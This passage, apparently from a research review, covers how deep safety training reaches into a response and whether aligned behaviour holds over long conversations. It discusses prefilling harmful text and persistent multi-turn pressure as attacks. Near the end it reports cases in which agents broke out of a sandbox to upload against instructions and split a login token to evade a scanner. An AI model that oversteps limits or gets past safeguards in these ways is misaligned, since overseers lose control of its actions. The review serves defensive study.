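| SeeUPO | 53.1% | 60.8% |

SeeUPO took about one and a half times as long per step as GRPO or GSPO. The gains are large, but the theory explains only part of them. Updating the turns in their natural order still reached 55.2% with Qwen3-14B. Without normalizing the advantages, which the theory permits, SeeUPO scored 39.9% on AppWorld, about the same as GRPO's 40.4%. Normalizing within groups, which breaks the proof, did almost as well as the recommended version. The proof also requires separate parameters for each turn, but a language model uses the same parameters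 for every turn. All methods used a clipping range of 0.2, hundreds of times wider than the range in the GSPO paper, so GSPO's clipping can hardly have taken effect.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing a whole response's noisy preference score among its tokens can amplify the noise. Their method first divides the score among sentences.

### Stable training and stable behaviour

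Most of the evidence for these methods concerns the stability of training, which Zheng, Lin and colleagues define as steady improvement in reward and benchmark scores, with no abrupt shifts in the model's internal state. This is different from the stability of a trained model's behaviour, which is whether the model, with its parameters fixed, keeps to its rules throughout a response or a long conversation.

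Training can fail without making a model's behaviour inconsistent, and inconsistent behaviour can follow training that appears stable. In one of the runs by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, GRPO trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. Within about 200 updates the model stopped calling the tool, and at update 600 it averaged 0.00 calls per problem, against 3.25 with their own method. Training had failed, but the model behaved consistently. A run with a smooth reward curve can still produce a model that avoids commas for 600 tokens and then uses one, because the average score can keep rising while some long answers fail near the end. To detect this, a developer has to test finished models at different response lengths, and the comparisons of GRPO and GSPO did not include such tests.

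## How far into a response alignment training reaches

A model that passes a safety test may have learned to avoid harmful text throughout a response, or only to open with a refusal, after which the rest follows almost automatically. The two kinds of model behave alike in ordinary use but differently when a response starts by complying with a harmful request.

### Measuring depth

To tell them apart, researchers compare the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from, one token at a time. They take a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $h$ written in advance, show both models the same prefix at each position $k$, and compute the divergence between their next-token probabilities:

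$$d_k = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\bigr).$$

If $d_k$ is close to zero, the fine-tuned model continues the harmful answer from that point just as the base model would.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions on 330 harmful requests. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They call this shallow safety alignment.

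Those first tokens are mostly stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to these requests. These phrases alone can make a model without safety training look safe. The Llama base model gave harmful output 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma the figures were 85.4% and 1.0%. Both models learned in pretraining that a response that opens as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can succeed by making the opening likely.

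The same tendency also makes a model more likely to give a harmful answer when the response already contains the start of one. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to the plain requests. When the response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of its completions were harmful, and with the first 40 tokens, 57.0% were.

This second, behavioural test is useful because a high divergence doesn't show that the change made the text safer. Some words also occur mainly at the start of a response, so a high value there may come from the words rather than the position. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two effects by subtracting each token's average divergence across the positions where it appears.

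### Why the updates gather at the start

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute shallow alignment to the base model's existing ability to continue a refusal once it has started. Suppose SFT trains on a refusal that starts with "I cannot", and the base model gives this opening a probability of 0.02 after a harmful request. Several tokens into the refusal, the base model might give the next token a probability of 0.99. The loss is about 3.9 at the opening and 0.01 at the later token. SFT raises the target token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.98 at the opening and 0.01 later. Training therefore mostly changes the predictions that start the refusal.

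The DPO gradient is a weighted difference between the log-probability gradients of a refusal and a harmful answer. The base model already assigns high probability to the late tokens of both responses, given the earlier ones, so those tokens contribute little to the gradient.

Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about gradient descent with either loss. Its main assumption is that, for every refusal and harmful answer in the training data, the base model gives each token after some position $t_c$ a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. The proof also needs a learning rate small enough to keep the total update small, and bounds on the loss gradient, on how fast the logits change with the parameters, and on the curvature of the next-token probabilities after $t_c$. Under these conditions, those probabilities stay close to the base model's throughout training. The theorem assumes that training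 gets the early tokens right.

Real models meet the main assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe values of around 0.5, which they count as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. At 0.5, the gradient at a late token is still half its maximum size, and a response has far more late tokens than early ones. Even at 0.99, the gradients at 300 late tokens could add up to about three times the gradient at one unlikely opening token if they all pointed in the same direction. The explanation probably still holds because the base model's remaining probability is largely on other wordings of the same refusal, so the late gradients teach phrasing, which has little to do with safety.

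In an earlier paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that position itself is the cause, because gradients weaken along the response and leave safety training unfinished at later positions. They say this happens because later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the signal, and because early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that matter early receive contributions from more terms of the loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones.

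Bach and colleagues look for tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, and treat them as a sign of unfinished learning. Finding such tokens is weak evidence, because each model's probabilities add up to 1, so some must exist wherever the two models differ. Bach and colleagues got stronger evidence by penalizing these tokens during generation, in proportion to the gap between the models. Harmful completions after a bad opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most benchmark scores barely changed. Because the penalty exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed, its success suggests that training had moved the later predictions in the right direction, but not far enough.

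The two accounts make different predictions about refusals that begin late in a response. If position weakens the gradient, it should be hard to train a model to break off a harmful answer at token 80. If the gradient depends on the base model's confidence, such a refusal should produce a large gradient because the base model gives it a very low probability. Experiments that train on late refusals favour the second account.

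### Recovery examples

A demonstration of a refusal contains only good prefixes. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse, so SFT provides almost no training on what to do after a bad beginning. This is compatible with the guarantees for likelihood training, which don't cover prefixes that the model would almost never reach by itself. The model can still end up continuing from such a prefix because of an unlucky sample or text that someone else supplied.

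DPO trains on harmful prefixes, since the rejected response is a harmful answer. But it only makes the next harmful token less likely and doesn't demonstrate how to return to a safe response.

Qi and colleagues supplied the missing demonstrations. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k}).$$

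Half the time $k$ was 0, so the refusal directly followed the request. Otherwise the refusal followed the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, with $k$ drawn at random from 1 to 100. The training data also included ordinary requests paired with the original model's own answers, to keep its other behaviour unchanged.

The divergence from the base model rose at later positions. The rate of harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the response began with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it began with 40. The model's win rate in a general comparison of answer quality fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. A few hundred examples were enough to teach the model to start refusing dozens of tokens into a response. This is hard to explain if later positions receive weak gradients simply because they are late.

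These examples resemble the data DAgger collects, because they pair bad states with expert advice. But the developer constructs the bad prefixes beforehand instead of sampling them from the model, so they may differ from the ones the model would produce, and DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over.

The mismatch did not prevent learning here, although in the reasoning experiments by Wu and colleagues, training on artificial errors did not teach models to correct their own. One likely reason is that the right response is nearly the same after every harmful prefix, whereas correcting a calculation requires finding the specific mistake.

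It does limit how far the lesson carries. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways and then tested it on responses that contained 50 tokens of harmful text, either at the very start or in the middle of a refusal:

| Harmful text in the training prefixes | Harmful completions, text at the start | Harmful completions, text inside a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
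| At the start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Inside a refusal | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Even a long, proper refusal did little to protect the model without recovery training. A model trained to recover at the start of a response recovered less reliably at other positions. For the last row, Lyu and colleagues tried 32 random positions in each example and trained on the one where the current model was most likely to continue the harmful text. This is closer to DAgger because the state chosen depends on the learner, but the harmful text still comes from a fixed dataset.

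In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that newer models, including gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4, still refused much less often as the harmful beginning grew longer. Training on recovery examples slowed this decline, but models trained this way refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens, well beyond the 100 tokens that Qi and colleagues used in training.

The models already had the information they needed to recognize harmful text partway through a response. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn mid-response and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at that point. The classifier separated harmful from benign text with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Recovery training may therefore only need to connect this existing recognition to refusal.

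### Reaching further without bad starts

Some methods reach later tokens without recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) kept the DPO loss but sorted the preference pairs from easy to hard and trained in three stages, resetting the reference model to the current model at each stage. They measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in a harmful answer. Across three models whose safety training had first been removed, the average drop at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method.

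A drop of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so standard DPO moved the late positions well away from the base model. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only small total updates. The staged method also lowered the probability of early tokens more than standard DPO did. The drop summed over all positions roughly tripled, about the same increase as at positions 20 to 100, so training became stronger everywhere without shifting towards the later tokens.

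Making one harmful text improbable does not guarantee a refusal, since the probability can move to another harmful wording. When Kumar and colleagues began responses to separate test requests with harmful text, about 45% of completions were harmful with standard DPO and 23% with their method. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly uneven result for another method that doesn't train on bad prefixes. That method lowered the average rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but one model stayed above 80%. The paper concludes that some models may still need explicit training on bad beginnings.

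### Does a score for the whole response help?

A sequence-level objective does not necessarily act on the whole sequence, because the probability of a harmful answer is a product of token probabilities, and one small factor makes the whole product small. Making the first token a million times less likely lowers the probability of a 100-token answer as much as making every token about 13% less likely. An objective that depends only on the probability of the whole answer does not distinguish between the two, although only the second changes what happens after a bad start.

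Reinforcement learning has a further difficulty, which Qi and colleagues describe for training on human preferences. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a bad prefix, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one. If one response in 10,000 starts with a bad prefix, a batch of 1,024 has only about a 10% chance of containing such a response. A whole-response score can teach a model to recover from mistakes only if the sampled responses contain them.

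Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested this directly. They trained two DeepSeek-distilled reasoning models on the same 5,000 prompts by SFT, by reinforcement learning on outcomes, and by a version of the latter called RECAP. In RECAP, half of the safety-related prompts came with a flawed beginning to the model's reasoning, taken from another model. The algorithm scored the final answer as usual and updated only the tokens after the inserted text. The table gives the share of safe answers to harmful requests, with and without a flawed beginning in the test:

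| Training | Llama-8B, normal | Llama-8B, flawed | Qwen-14B, normal | Qwen-14B, flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% | 68.7% | 49.2% |
| SFT | 73.5% | 57.5% | 85.4% | 59.1% |
| Outcome reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

Outcome training beat SFT even after flawed beginnings, so scoring the whole response, or training on the model's own text, did help. The comparison depends on the SFT demonstrations, though, and *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that the safety gains from SFT vary greatly between datasets. Outcome training still left a large gap between responses with and without a flawed beginning. A flawed beginning lowered the Llama model's score by 18 percentage points with outcome training, 16 with SFT and one with RECAP.

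The last two rows are the cleaner comparison because they use the same reward and algorithm and differ only in their prefixes. When Peng and colleagues inserted safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no inserted text, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning. Inserting flawed reasoning into every harmful prompt also worked less well than inserting it into only some of them, because the model then got no practice at starting safely by itself.

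The original models gave unsafe answers to roughly a third or more of these requests, so ordinary reinforcement learning must have sampled many bad beginnings early on. A model that already refuses almost all such requests would produce fewer bad beginnings, and might gain less from outcome training than these two did. Recovery is also easier inside the reasoning, where the user may never see the part that went wrong, than in a visible answer, where a refusal at token 900 comes after most of the harm.

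Training that scores only the final answer can leave harmful material in the reasoning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards safe reasoning and consistency between the reasoning and the answer, as well as a safe and useful answer.

### Stating the decision first

Training can also make use of the influence of early tokens. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a short assessment of what the user wants, then state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then respond. In the simpler version of this training, the reward is 1 if the stated decision matches the known nature of the conversation and a response follows it.

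The trained model was compared with the same model before training, using the same instructions for both. The two models diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and then less as the response went on. Training therefore changed more positions than training a stock refusal would, but it still mainly changed what comes before the response.

On five safety tests, the average share of safe responses from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 59.9% to 90.4% with the training, but only to 66.3% with the instructions alone. Safety fell most when Ma and colleagues removed the stated decision, while removing the assessment mainly made the model refuse more harmless requests. The full method had already increased such refusals, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test.

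Much of the model's safety still depends on a few tokens near the start. When Ma and colleagues overwrote the stated decision, the responses became safer or less safe to match, which gives reason to doubt their claim that the design removes the single weak point of shallow alignment. Training did make the response itself more robust to a wrong decision.

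## Whether aligned behaviour holds over long conversations and tasks

A model that follows its rules throughout one response can still break them later in the conversation, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. The horizon $H$ is now the number of model turns. The theory's prediction depends on whether we count every violation or only the number of conversations with at least one.

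### What the theory predicts

Suppose a conversation scores 1 if it contains any violation and 0 otherwise. If the model can represent a demonstrator who never breaks the rule, the guarantee for SFT doesn't get worse as conversations get longer. In the earlier example with 10,000 demonstrations, the chance that a conversation contains a violation is at most 0.4%, whether it has 10 turns or 100. If every violation adds 1 to the score, the expected total can grow with $H$ even when the model behaves the same way at every turn.

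If a model breaks a rule with probability 0.1% at each turn, regardless of earlier turns, its chance of at least one violation in 100 turns is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%, and the expected number of violations is 0.1. Both figures grow with the number of turns, but the model's behaviour does not drift, since it is as likely to break the rule on the hundredth turn as on the first.

This growth doesn't contradict the guarantee for SFT, which assumes that the demonstrations are as long as the conversations the model will have. Salmani and Lewis (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that most safety training uses short examples with a single harmful prompt. With 10,000 single exchanges as demonstrations, the bound is 0.4% per turn, which allows a 33% chance of a violation over 100 turns. A million single exchanges contain as many turns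 as 10,000 long conversations and would bring the 100-turn figure back to about 0.4%, but only if turn 100 looked like turn 1. Long demonstrations therefore help mainly because they contain long histories.

The guarantee also assumes that users behave as they did in the training data. A user who keeps rewording a refused request is searching for conversation histories in which the model complies, and a bound on the average over ordinary users doesn't cover that case.

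### Telling a constant rate from a rising one

Now suppose the violation rate is 0.1% per turn until the first violation and 20% per turn afterwards. The chance of any violation in 100 turns is still 9.5%, but the expected number of violations rises from 0.1 to about 1.05. The share of replies that break the rule grows from 0.1% at turn 1 to about 2% at turn 100. A test that records only whether each conversation contained a violation would give both models the same score.

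To tell them apart, one can borrow survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event. Its central quantity is the hazard $h(t)$, the chance that the first violation comes at turn $t$ if there has been none so far. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, estimated it with the regression

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i^{\top}\beta,$$

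where $X_i$ describes the conditions of run $i$ and $\alpha_t$ is a separate baseline for each step. If $\alpha_t$ stays level, the length of the run has no effect of its own.

The task was a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the model could wait or take a smaller reward and end the run. In 84,540 runs with eight older models, about 17% ended early. About 6% ended right at the start, and an average of less than 1% ended at each later step, so the rate fell after the start instead of climbing with length. But each run stopped at its first lapse, so the experiment can't show whether one lapse leads to another.

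For that, one has to follow conversations past the first violation and compare two rates:

| What happens | First violations, among conversations without one so far | Violations after an earlier one, compared at the same turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant rate | Level | No higher |
| The model gets worse as the history grows | Rising | No higher |
| One lapse encourages the next | Level | Higher |
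| Some conversations are harder than others | Falling | Higher |

The pattern in the last row can look like the one above it. Suppose the model commits a violation on 1% of turns with the 10% of users who bring up certain topics, and never with other users. Conversations that already contain a violation then have a 1% chance of another on each turn, ten times the initial average of 0.1%, even though no violation caused another. Among conversations without a violation, the rate falls to about 0.04% after 100 turns because most of the difficult conversations have already had one. Real data can mix these patterns, so the most reliable test is again to replace the violation with a good reply and see whether the rest of the conversation improves.

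*TAF-MED* (2026) shows how much the rate of unsafe replies depends on which conversations are counted. In 4,000 three-turn medical conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves, 26% of replies were unsafe at the first turn, 63% at the second and 53% at the third. But of the 1,350 conversations with no unsafe reply in the first two turns, only 17% had one at the third. Nearly nine in ten of the unsafe third-turn replies came in conversations that already had an unsafe reply.

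The figures pool several models and kinds of question, so they don't establish that lapses caused further lapses. At the second turn, questions about what other people do led to unsafe replies 80% of the time, compared with 22% for questions about obtaining drugs. About a fifth of the conversations that were unsafe at the second turn were safe again at the third.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) has a similar ambiguity. The quarter of its adversarial conversations with the most accumulated drift lasted a median of 4.2 rounds before failure, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. Drift could have caused the failures, or the difficulty of the conversations could have caused both the drift and the failures.

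### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

Three turns are too few to show what happens in a long conversation. Salmani and Lewis had a simulated user pursue one harmful goal for much longer. They tested three open models on two requests, for specialized medical advice and for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply.

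For short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every step, for the user as well as the model, up to the model's sixth reply. This gave 2,048 complete conversations per tree, and they built ten trees for each model and request. For long conversations, they followed 2,500 single paths per model and request up to a depth of 101. Depth counts the messages of both sides, so this was the model's 51st reply. The table gives the share of safe replies at the 1st, 6th and 51st:

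| Model | Medical request | Weapons request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% → 46% → 28% | 100% → 55% → 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% → 43% → 22% | 100% → 61% → 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85% → 38% → 15% | 100% → 52% → 36% |

A constant rate would have left these shares level, so the rate did change during the conversations. Averaged over the six cases, safety fell by 47 percentage points over the five replies after the first, and by only 19 points over the next 45. A test with five or six turns would have caught most of the decline, but it would not have shown how low safety eventually fell.

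The user's messages generally became safer. After a depth of 30 to 40, the classifier labelled about half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the model's replies continued to get worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the replies depend on the accumulated history and can't be explained by increasingly harmful requests. They also warn that a message can look harmless and still pursue the original goal. For example, "Continue" looks safe, but it is a request for more harmful content if the model was halfway through a set of harmful instructions. The messages may also have become milder because the simulated user, itself a language model, drifted out of its assigned role.

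The study has no control group with an ordinary user, so it can't separate the effect of conversation length from that of pressure. It also reports the share of safe replies at each point in the conversation without separating conversations that had already failed from those that hadn't. Using the saved conversations to separate them would show whether models that had stayed safe for 20 replies were still becoming more likely to fail.

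### Drift with ordinary users

Most research on conversations without a hostile user has looked at persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from its assigned or usual character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li et al. that found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. Bogdanov and colleagues cite *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025), which used simulated conversations, as evidence that errors can compound over turns.

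More recent work suggests that the topic matters more than the number of turns. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded three open models' internal activity when they behaved as ordinary assistants and when they played other characters. The difference between the average activity in the two cases gives a direction, and a model's position along it measures how assistant-like its current state is. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

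The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change in position from the previous reply. So a model that seems to have drifted may mostly be responding to what the user has just written, and a practical request might bring it back. The position still has some bearing on safety, because models that were further from the assistant end after one turn were more likely to answer a harmful question at the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

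*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used real sessions instead of simulated ones. Programmers and other volunteers donated 57 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, each 28 to 2,484 user turns long. The researchers copied a session at some point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.

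In one representative session, 17 of 23 models became less assistant-like by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale. A model might answer "Python" where it would normally say it has no preferences. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly, which doesn't fit compounding errors. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the shift seems to come from working on real code in general rather than from anything that went wrong in a particular session.

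The size of the shift is uncertain. It averaged 0.165 points in the main judge model's scores, but scores from judges in other model families differed even on its direction. Having a favourite programming language is also very different from causing harm. The more practical finding is that after a long session, some models added explanations when told to output a single command, a failure to follow instructions that a program can check.

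Some much larger claims about drift rest on no measurements. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift cuts agents' task success from 87% to 51% and accelerates over hundreds of interactions. These numbers are projections from 847 simulated workflows, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions and aren't evidence about real agents.

### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, uses the "any violation" measure, under which a conversation passes only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, the model's replies were harmless 99.3% of the time. In multi-turn tests, only 60% of conversations passed (±14 points). At a constant failure rate of 0.7% per turn, the pass rate would take about 73 turns to fall to 60%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because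 the tests use different grading rules and the simulated users in the multi-turn tests steer towards a harmful outcome.

Anthropic's reviewers observed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The card lists sustaining judgments over a long conversation as an area for improvement. The pass rate for self-harm conversations rose to 94% with the instructions Anthropic adds on its own website.

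Persistence can also make an agent that works alone for hours riskier, even if its judgment at each step is no worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, while the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for a public upload to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and made the upload. Earlier models had a lower rate of violations because they gave up at the same obstacle.

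In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but together they evaded the scanner. Scoring actions one at a time can miss such a violation, which is a reason to judge the whole run.

### Four causes and what training can reach

At least four things can make a model less reliable late in a conversation:

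- Its instructions may lose influence as other text accumulates. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the hypothesis that the model's attention to the original instructions decays as the conversation grows.
- Its own lapses may encourage more, as in the self-conditioning found in long calculations.
- The user may apply pressure, by repeating a request or presenting it as fiction or research.
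- The history may simply be unlike anything in the training data, even if it contains no mistakes and the user is friendly.

The choice of objective affects these causes less than the choice of training text does:

| Cause | SFT on fixed conversations | On-policy distillation | Outcome training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diluted instructions | Helps if the demonstrations are long | Helps if the samples are long and the teacher still follows the instructions | Helps if the score checks early instructions late in the conversation |
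| The model's own lapses | Needs added examples of recovery | Helps if the samples contain lapses and the teacher advises well after them | Helps if the samples contain lapses and the score rewards recovery |
| User pressure | Covers only the pressure in the dataset | Needs a realistic user who responds to the model | Needs the same, and a score that pressure can't distort |
| Unfamiliar histories | Reaches only histories in the dataset | Reaches those the model now produces | Reaches those the model now produces |

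The last two methods have an advantage only if training includes whole conversations. If developers sample one reply to each stored prompt, only that reply is on-policy, and the earlier turns come from another source. Simulated users also limit what the model can learn, because they will miss some of the ways real people behave.

The scoring rule also affects whether a model learns to recover from a lapse. Suppose a 100-reply conversation gets 1 point if it contains no violation and 0 otherwise. A conversation with one lapse followed by 99 good replies then gets the same score as one with 50 lapses, so training doesn't reward recovery. With a point for each safe reply, the two conversations score 99 and 50, but serious violations are penalised too lightly. An agent that deletes an important file once in 100 turns still gets 99% of the points. A developer who wants both prevention and recovery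 would need a large penalty for serious violations and some credit for what the model does afterwards.

Scoring whole conversations could also credit early replies for later results. A question about the user's intentions at turn 2 may prevent a harmful answer at turn 8, but it gets no credit for that if each reply is scored separately. Whole-conversation scoring might therefore help with the weakness that Anthropic's reviewers noticed, in which the model assisted before it knew what the user wanted.

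### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to shorten the history. Coding agents already do this by compacting a session into a summary when it gets too long. Compaction didn't help with persona drift, though. Ding and colleagues found an average change of only 0.03 points across 169 compactions. This fits their finding that the shift appears early and comes from the kind of text in the history, since a summary of a coding session is still about coding.

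Restating the instructions worked better. A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all models back to their usual assistant manner. It seems to act as a general reset rather than a specific cure for drift, because it also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted. For other format instructions, a reminder that didn't mention the persona worked equally well. In the ledger experiments described earlier, restating the correct count also allowed a model to recover. A reminder probably helps less against a determined user, who can keep arguing afterwards.

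One can also intervene in the model's internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* sets a minimum for the model's position along its axis and pushes the position back up whenever it falls below. The paper reports that steering models towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a dangerous character. Intervening this way leaves the model's training unchanged and targets only failures that involve a change of persona.

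There is less public evidence on training. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that diluted instructions are a cause, but OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't state whether the training used demonstrations, rewards or both. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company reports that changes to its policies and training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These results come from internal tests of difficult cases, and without the starting rates they don't show how often the model still fails.

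A model's own long conversations are useful training text only if someone or something outside the model judges them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that groups of models that retrain on their own output with no outside correction can't gain information about a human standard of safety and may lose some of what they had. A teacher, a human label or a reliable checker supplies the missing information.

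Rewards for whole conversations are still the least tested of these remedies. The multi-turn experiments with SeeUPO measured task success, not whether the agents followed their rules. Peng and colleagues compared SFT with outcome training only on single responses, and they used different training text for each method. None of these studies compares the two methods on aligned behaviour over long conversations using the same model and data.

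A developer could run such a comparison by having one model hold several thousand long conversations with a simulated user and having a checker label every reply. One copy of the model would train by SFT on the conversations without violations, and another would train on all of them with the labels as rewards. A third copy would train with the same rewards but generate new conversations as it improved, to show whether fresh samples matter. The developer would then measure how often each copy's first violation occurs at each turn, and how each copy continues after the same violation is inserted into a conversation.
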